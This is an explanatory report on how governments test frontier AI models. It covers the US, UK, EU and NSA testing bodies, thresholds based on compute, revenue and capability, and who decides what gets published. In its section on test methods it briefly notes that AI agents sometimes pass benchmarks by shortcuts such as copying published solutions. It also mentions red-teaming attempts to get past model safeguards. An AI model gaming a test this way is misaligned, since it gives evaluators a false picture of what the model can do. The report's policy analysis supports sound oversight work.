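# When Governments Test AI Models, What They Publish, and Who Decides

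## What a government evaluation of an AI model is and who carries it out

An official evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model's capabilities or safeguards that a government body carries out or orders someone else to carry out. Most of the models tested are frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. The United States and the United Kingdom set up the first bodies for this work in 2023, and the European Union and several other governments followed. Some tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, take place before the developer releases the model to the public, and others take place after release.

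Governments test models early because a model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a program can also help a hacker find it. Without its own tests, a government knows only what the developer chooses to tell it.

### What the tests measure

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) when official testing had barely started. Belfield expected testing to cover dual-use capabilities (skills with both peaceful and harmful uses), effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The American programme turned out narrower. Its testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which concentrates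 on "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples of these are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control.

In a cyber test, evaluators typically give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and see whether it can find the flaw, write code that exploits it and move on to other machines. In biology and chemistry, evaluators avoid building an actual weapon by using stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory technique or harmless experiments that require similar skills. Tests of autonomy measure how long a task the model can finish without human intervention. They are relevant to loss of control because a system that can work alone for days is harder to supervise.

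Evaluators separately test a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, by trying to get past them. A model can score high on dangerous skills and still be hard to misuse, or score low and be easy to misuse, so a result means little unless the reader knows whether it measures capabilities or safeguards. For a capability test, evaluators may want a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, since that is what an attacker who got past them would have.

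In the United States, CAISI gives foreign models extra scrutiny. It checks them for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later) and signs of foreign influence, and it tracks how widely the models have been adopted.

### How evaluators test a model

The cheapest method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software can mark automatically. Early in 2026 the American centre asked for comments on draft guidance for such tests. NIST acknowledged in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

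A high benchmark score may reflect memory rather than skill if the questions, or close copies of them, appeared in the model's training text. Evaluators call this train-test overlap. NIST lists how to measure it as an open question, along with whether publishing a benchmark spoils it for later use. An agent, which is a model connected to software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal, can sometimes pass a test by a shortcut, such as finding a published solution and copying it. The American centre wrote about this kind of cheating in NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. It also described red-teaming competitions there, in which participants play the attacker and race to devise new attacks on models and their defences.

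None of this measures directly how much a model helps a person, which is often what officials most want to know. For that, researchers run a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describe these studies as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial, the design that medicine uses for new drugs. Researchers split volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. Then

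uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose 35 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups of that size, the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27. A minister who reads only "15 points" would be far too confident in the result. Trials large enough to narrow the range are expensive and slow, which is a problem when a developer plans to release the model within weeks.

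The method is still unsettled. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies, and the American centre published its own first draft of guidance only on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

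### How an official evaluation differs from a company's own tests and from a private audit

Developers also test their own models, usually first. They publish selected results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. A developer knows its model better than any outsider does and can examine it earlier in training, but also has a financial interest in selling it.

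Private auditors are outside companies or non-profits that the developer normally picks and often pays. Government evaluators do not answer to the developer. They can run the same test on rival companies' models and draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor has. CAISI's listed partners include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the intelligence agencies.

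It is not always clear whether an evaluation counts as official. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 Transformer article, describes a draft bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to use government-licensed auditors, but not to follow their recommendations. Although the audit would be legally required, the developer would still be the auditor's client. The audit would count as an official evaluation only if a government body ordered that particular test.

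An official evaluation is also not a licence. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the American version as a place to ask "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" and added that the government would not regulate the models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. One dispute in 2026 is whether testing has stayed that separate from permission.

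### The five steps from trigger to disclosure

Every official evaluation passes through the same five steps, and different people hold the choice at each.

1. Trigger. Some fact or event causes the evaluation to begin. It may be a threshold, which is a stated level of computing power, spending or measured capability above which a rule applies. It may also be an accident, or a rival country's new model. Lawmakers or a president choose the trigger when they write a rule. Where there is no rule, the choice falls to the testing body, or to a developer who offers a model for testing.

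2. Access. The evaluators need the model. If the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) on its own computers, the developer decides what to share, unless a law compels it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on top of earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, they allow evaluations both before and after release. An open-weight model is different, because anyone can download it. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in that form in June 2026, the American centre could assess it without asking.

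3. Test. The evaluators choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. These choices can change the answer a great deal. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an attacker may only need one success. The developer has some influence here as well, through the version it supplies and the days it allows.

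4. Report. The testing body writes up what it found and how sure it is. It chooses how much to explain and who sees the first draft. Often the developer is an early reader, so that it can repair a weakness before release.

5. Disclosure decision. Somebody decides whether, when and in how much detail to publish. That may be the testing body, its political superiors, or the developer if a contract gives it a say. In the United States the choice visibly moved upwards in June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

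A government body that tests a model does not necessarily control what happens next, and a government can act on a model without publishing test results or relying on them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The department's testing centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

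### The bodies that do the testing

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios traces to a 2023 executive order under President Biden. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* pointed out that the new name no longer contained the word "safety". The centre stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It kept testing models through voluntary agreements, but it also took on the job, unusual for a testing body, of defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

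The date of the latest name change is less certain. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory material, but leaves existing statutes and contracts unchanged. By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre was therefore most likely renamed within those two weeks, as an administrative step following the order. The change probably needed no vote in Congress, because no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities.

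The lack of a statute also leaves the centre weak. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and noted that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to heed it. Its independence came into question in the autumn. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and that its staff answered to the White House.

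CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has no direct regulatory powers either, but by Transformer's count it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Transformer saw none that CAISI had found, although this may be partly because of what the companies chose to publish.

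The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model and request access to it for that purpose, so it depends less on developers' goodwill than the British and American institutes do. Those institutes also test models, but they are not backed by a statute and cannot regulate.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, joined the official testers in 2026. That year, Executive Order 14409 defined a "covered frontier model" by a classified threshold for cyber capability. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which leaves room for an intelligence agency to run classified ones. The NSA also normally works in secret, so its results are harder to make public.

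### Who reads the results

The developer has the most immediate use for a result. If evaluators find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer needs to know the exact method before release to fix the weakness. The method would also be the most dangerous part of the result to publish.

Other government agencies use the results to prepare. A cyber defence agency that learns what the next models can do has some weeks to warn hospitals and power companies and get flaws fixed. It needs to know what kind of attack to expect and how soon, and it can receive this information in confidence.

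Legislators read results to decide whether the law needs changing and whether the testing body is doing its job. Khanna (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Regular reports make it easier for legislators to notice when something is missing.

Buyers want to compare AI models, and the largest buyer is often the government. According to NIST, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. A hospital or bank choosing a model also needs to compare products but has no such arrangement, so it depends on whatever information is public.

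Allied governments use each other's results to avoid repeating work and to learn about models they cannot access themselves. The British and American institutes have run joint tests since 2024, under every name the American institute has had except its newest. Smaller countries usually have less to offer in exchange for access and may have to rely on a summary.

The public, including researchers and journalists, can use published results to check both a company's claims about its own product and the government's decisions. Outsiders can judge officials' decision to hold back a model or let it through only if they can see what the evaluators found.

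## Triggers based on computing power, revenue and spending

Most laws on frontier models identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is one FLOP, and the main legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Some laws add a second threshold based on the developer's revenue or spending.

Crossing one of these thresholds rarely leads directly to a government test. Of six prominent laws and bills in Europe, the United States and South Korea, only a US Senate bill would have government evaluators test every model above its threshold. The others require developers to notify an authority, publish documents or hire outside assessors. These duties still matter for testing because a government must know that a model exists before it can test it.

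### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Ideally, a threshold for dangerous models would measure danger, but a developer gets test results only once it has a model to test, and it learns how many people use the model only after release. If a law demands precautions during training, the developer has to know by then that the law applies. It can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats this timing problem as one of the main considerations in choosing a threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter AI bill, in September 2024.

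Compute is also hard to hide, because a training run near the thresholds occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and the data centre's operator can see it. Bommasani and colleagues consider this a strength of the measure, but note that an outsider may need to monitor the developer's computers to check how much compute was used.

Regulators often cannot see how much computing power a developer uses. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The state's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. In practice, each developer counts its own FLOP and decides whether it has passed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier New York rule on AI also let companies judge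 for themselves whether it covered them, and that widespread inaction followed.

### How to calculate training compute

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

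Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost five times the EU line of 10²⁵ and a little under half the US line of 10²⁶.

Developers usually keep training a model after this first long run. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. If this later training takes another 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, just above the US line. California's SB 53 counts the whole total because it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer could therefore release a model below the line and cross it months later by training the same model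 further.

In this example, an error of 5% in the estimate would change the answer, so it matters how developers count training compute. South Korea's draft guidelines offer theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs as methods, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to the subject.

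The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they run and how fast they work. If 20,000 chips run for 70 days, each at 40% of a possible 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is again about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who has both the developer's formula and the data centre's logs can compare them.

### Where the lines are and what happens above them

The US computing threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. CSIS found that most state bills still use the threshold as their reference point, and that the negotiators of the EU AI Act had also used it as a benchmark.

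| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Revenue or spending test | What crossing the line brings about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notification to the Commission within two weeks; the developer must evaluate the model, manage its risks, secure it and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶, including later training | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties | Publication of a transparency report; above the revenue line, also a safety framework |
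| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties | Publication duties close to California's; incident reports |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | At least 10²⁶ | None, but the model must also be state of the art and able to affect life, safety or rights widely | A risk-management programme and documents for the ministry |
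| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | None | A government test; no release without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill of July 2026 | Over 10²⁶, including later training | Large developer: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: a published report on each new model, and incident reports. Large: also a published safety framework, registration and a yearly audit. Very large: also licensed outside assessors |

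The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images. Its developer must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

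The deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before training ends. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to, and the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify the EU based on its plans, but would have no obligations to California until the later training pushed the total over 10²⁶. The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, but a notification does not oblige it to run its own test.

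California and New York mostly require developers to publish information. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers earning less than $500 million must publish a transparency report, and larger ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Alston & Bird says the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York copied much of this. Its final RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ computing threshold and revenue figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

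South Korea also chose 10²⁶ FLOP, but the lawyer Eichen points out in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model has to meet all three of the law's criteria. The other two, being state of the art and having potentially widespread effects, call for judgment. A developer whose model meets all three must send the science ministry its safety documents within three months. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* expected the law to cover only a very limited set of models at the start. The ministry is deferring most fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is small for a company that can afford a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

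The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the exception. It would require every developer of a system "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The bill does not mention later training, so the developer of the example model might argue that only its first run, of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, counts.

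### Why some laws also count money

Unlike compute triggers, revenue and spending triggers sort developers by how much they can afford to spend on paperwork. They are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most elaborate version. A developer becomes "large" only if it and its affiliates together pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds over the previous 36 months. Because these are three-year totals, the $5 billion threshold for a "very large" developer averages about $1.7 billion a year. Spending includes the costs of development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records them, which makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by changing its bookkeeping.

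Requiring a laboratory to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds leaves a gap. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would still have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, audit or outside assessment. A young laboratory could be in this position because it can fund itself with investors' money while it trains its first large model.

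A June 2026 draft from the same sponsors would have exempted more developers. It counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no revenue test for its lowest tier.

New York's 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, which narrowed the group of developers with the fuller duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on general measures of company size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, and observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by a measure such as headcount. They added that a huge company from another industry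 could fall under the rules merely for experimenting with AI.

The state legislature acknowledged this weakness in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

### How well does training compute track risk?

Training keeps getting more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given skill every year, a skill that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years. A developer who trained a model with that skill then would be far below every American compute threshold.

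The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made legislators worry about this in early 2025, because it reportedly cost only $6 million. That figure was misleading. CSIS notes that hundreds of experiments preceded the final training run and that the full cost seems to have been much higher. To deal with such cases, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a developer that spent over $5 million in compute on one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months.

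A second difficulty is that developers now get more ability out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. Reasoning for a million tokens on a single question uses 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is tiny next to the training run, but it can be enough to solve a hard problem the model would otherwise fail. Even the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which defines computing power broadly enough to include running a model, sets its threshold by training alone.

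Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, makes the counting harder still. Suppose a developer distils the 400-billion-parameter model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 2 trillion tokens that the large model wrote. There are at least three ways to count:

- The small model's own training takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half a percent of the US line.
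- Adding the large model's work in writing those tokens, 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, gives about 2 × 10²⁴, still only 2% of the line.
- Adding the large model's entire training as well gives about 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the line.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU counts the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled model is general-purpose, so a developer cannot avoid that category by shrinking the model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the provision before the final text. CSIS thinks they probably realised that a rule naming only distillation would not cover other techniques for making small, powerful models. That is a fair objection to the wording, but deleting the provision left the law without special treatment for distilled models.

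The opposite complaint is that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the compute used for a typical leading model quadruples each year, the successors to today's 10²⁵ models will exceed 10²⁶ in about 20 months. A category meant for a few exceptional models could then cover most serious developers, including some whose models are ordinary by that time.

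Epoch AI's count of three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is best read as a minimum. The true number is probably already higher, because all three came out in 2025 and developers rarely publish the compute behind newer models. Compute is hard to hide from the data-centre operator, who can see a large training run, but the public mostly has to rely on estimates.

### The case for using compute as a first filter

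Some critics would drop compute altogether. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls compute "not a reliable predictor of risk" and proposes that South Korea's official AI safety institute test models after release and publish the findings. Such tests would measure what a model can do, but they would come too late to prevent harm from the release itself. The institute would also need a way to choose which models to test first.

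Bommasani and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still see a use for compute. They add that it does not reflect how developers distribute their models or how widely people adopt them, and that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. They conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve a closer look, and that it should not be used alone. Commenters on their draft disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but everyone who addressed the subject agreed that the thresholds had significant flaws.

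The filter argument is persuasive for harmless models above the threshold. The developer has to do some paperwork and the regulator has to take a closer look, but that review can clear the model. The argument is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the regulator won't review them unless the law includes another trigger. Newsom raised this danger when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

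The EU can correct both kinds of error. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk based on other evidence. Bommasani and colleagues list evidence it may consider, including the number of parameters, energy use, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds miss. South Korea's extra criteria only help with the first kind of error, because a model has to meet them in addition to the compute threshold.

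### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed number will go out of date. Larger training runs are a reason to raise a compute threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers keep the power to replace the measure as well as the number.

American lawmakers have mostly not let regulators change what these laws cover. According to CSIS, an early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but the attorney general could not have brought them under the law without new legislation. The legislature dropped that reporting requirement. The final law provides for recommendations on whether to update its key definitions, while New York's law gives officials some power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under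 the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons for the decision. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

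Allowing the thresholds to be raised but not lowered makes sense for revenue and spending, because inflation gradually brings smaller companies over a fixed dollar figure. For compute, it conflicts with the bill's standard. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances made models at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary would need a lower threshold to meet the standard, but Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

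## Triggers based on measured capability

A government can test what a model can do and act when the result crosses a set threshold, instead of counting the computing power used to build it. A model that can break into networks would then count as dangerous no matter how little computing power its developer used. But nobody can run the test until the model exists in some form, and the test can give the wrong answer.

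Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a government test of hacking ability instead of the compute figure used in President Biden's 2023 order. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that this makes it a sounder basis for reviewing models, because a benchmark can measure when a model has become dangerous. A hacking test is closer than a FLOP count to the harm that worries officials, but its value as a trigger also depends on how accurate it is and whether developers know what the threshold is.

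### The benchmark, the threshold and the label in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the system. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, led the work. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Commerce, which houses the civilian testing centre, therefore had only an advisory role in designing the trigger.

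The officials had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and other defence officials.

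The sentence doesn't make clear which determination it means. Read strictly, it lets the NSA director choose the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says the director would decide which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as having both powers, and objects that no outsider with technical expertise could then catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but they are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays several of them for other work.

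The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would stay below it, no matter how worrying the civilian centre found its biology results.

A developer of a covered model can choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. But it can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The developer may not learn how its model scored, because under the order, officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

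In practice, the NSA probably can't label a model without the developer's help until the model is released and the NSA can use it as any customer would. That is too late for a pre-deployment evaluation of that model, but the developer would have some warning about its next one.

### What a "covered frontier model" reportedly is

The administration said it finished the framework on time, but it did not publish it. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. Outsiders know about the definition mostly from people who heard about the meetings between officials and AI companies at the White House on 4 August 2026.

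According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model is closed-source (the developer doesn't release the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that a person familiar with the briefing said the same.

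The Wall Street Journal's account is a little narrower and closer to the order. It limits the state-of-the-art capabilities to cybersecurity and hacking, as established by performance benchmarks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) also reports a worry that companies and the White House could interpret the phrase differently. Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that SpaceX and Meta might not be covered.

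"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so it fits poorly with a fixed threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly calls "frontier" "a moving relative benchmark". Suppose the best model in spring solves 65 of 100 hacking tasks, and officials consider that dangerous. By winter, the best model solves 90. A new model that solves 65 is no longer state of the art, but it can still do everything that alarmed officials in spring.

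A relative threshold still has some merit. If attackers can already use a model that solves 90 tasks, another that solves 65 adds little danger, and defenders may already have fixed many of the flaws it could find. But all models could become more dangerous together, and each new one would then look ordinary by comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about developers' own policies, several of which measure risk relative to competitors.

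Public sources don't settle whether the fixed threshold or the relative phrase decides a close case. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

### Capability criteria in the European Union

The EU also uses a relative standard. Its compute threshold is based on a legal test of whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

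When the Commission applies that standard to a model below the compute threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these concern how the developer built the model and how many people use it. The criterion closest to the American benchmark covers test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

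Annex XIII sets no threshold for these test results and gives no weights for the criteria, so a developer can see what kind of evidence counts but can't work out in advance how much is enough. This is still better than the American position, where the test, the score and the reasoning may all be secret.

The EU designation covers systemic risks in general, not only hacking, and it imposes legal duties, whereas the American label leads to a voluntary programme. A developer that objects to the designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, starting six months after the decision.

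### When developers promise to tell a government

Large developers have set their own capability thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous skills they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A few include a promise to inform the authorities. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level, its baseline at the time. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

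Google DeepMind's wording is considerably weaker than Anthropic's. The company only "aims" to share information, and a developer that believes its safeguards work could decide that the risk is no longer unmitigated and tell nobody. Anthropic's notice depended on how much protection the model needed, so good safeguards would not remove the reason to send it. But both companies ran their own tests and judged the results.

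Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. A government that used these commitments as a trigger would have trouble telling whether a company had kept them.

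Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to notify the government at a precise score is easier to fine than one that promises to consider it, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive to write vague commitments.

### Some test has to come first

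Capability triggers are circular. A government wants to run a full test on any model dangerous enough to need one, but it needs a test to find out which models those are. A compute threshold avoids this problem because applying it takes only arithmetic.

Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to refer their own models. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. The developer has to rely on its own tests to know whether to ask. An official evaluation is meant to check those tests, but it begins only if their results have already made the developer suspect that the model qualifies. An honest developer with a poor hacking test could therefore release a dangerous model without thinking to refer it.

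The government could instead screen every serious model before release. If the NSA could run even a short benchmark on each one, developers would not have to guess which ones to refer. Since the programme is voluntary, every developer would have to agree. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One, though he may have been talking as much about using the models as about testing them. It was not clear then that the pre-release programme was fully operating.

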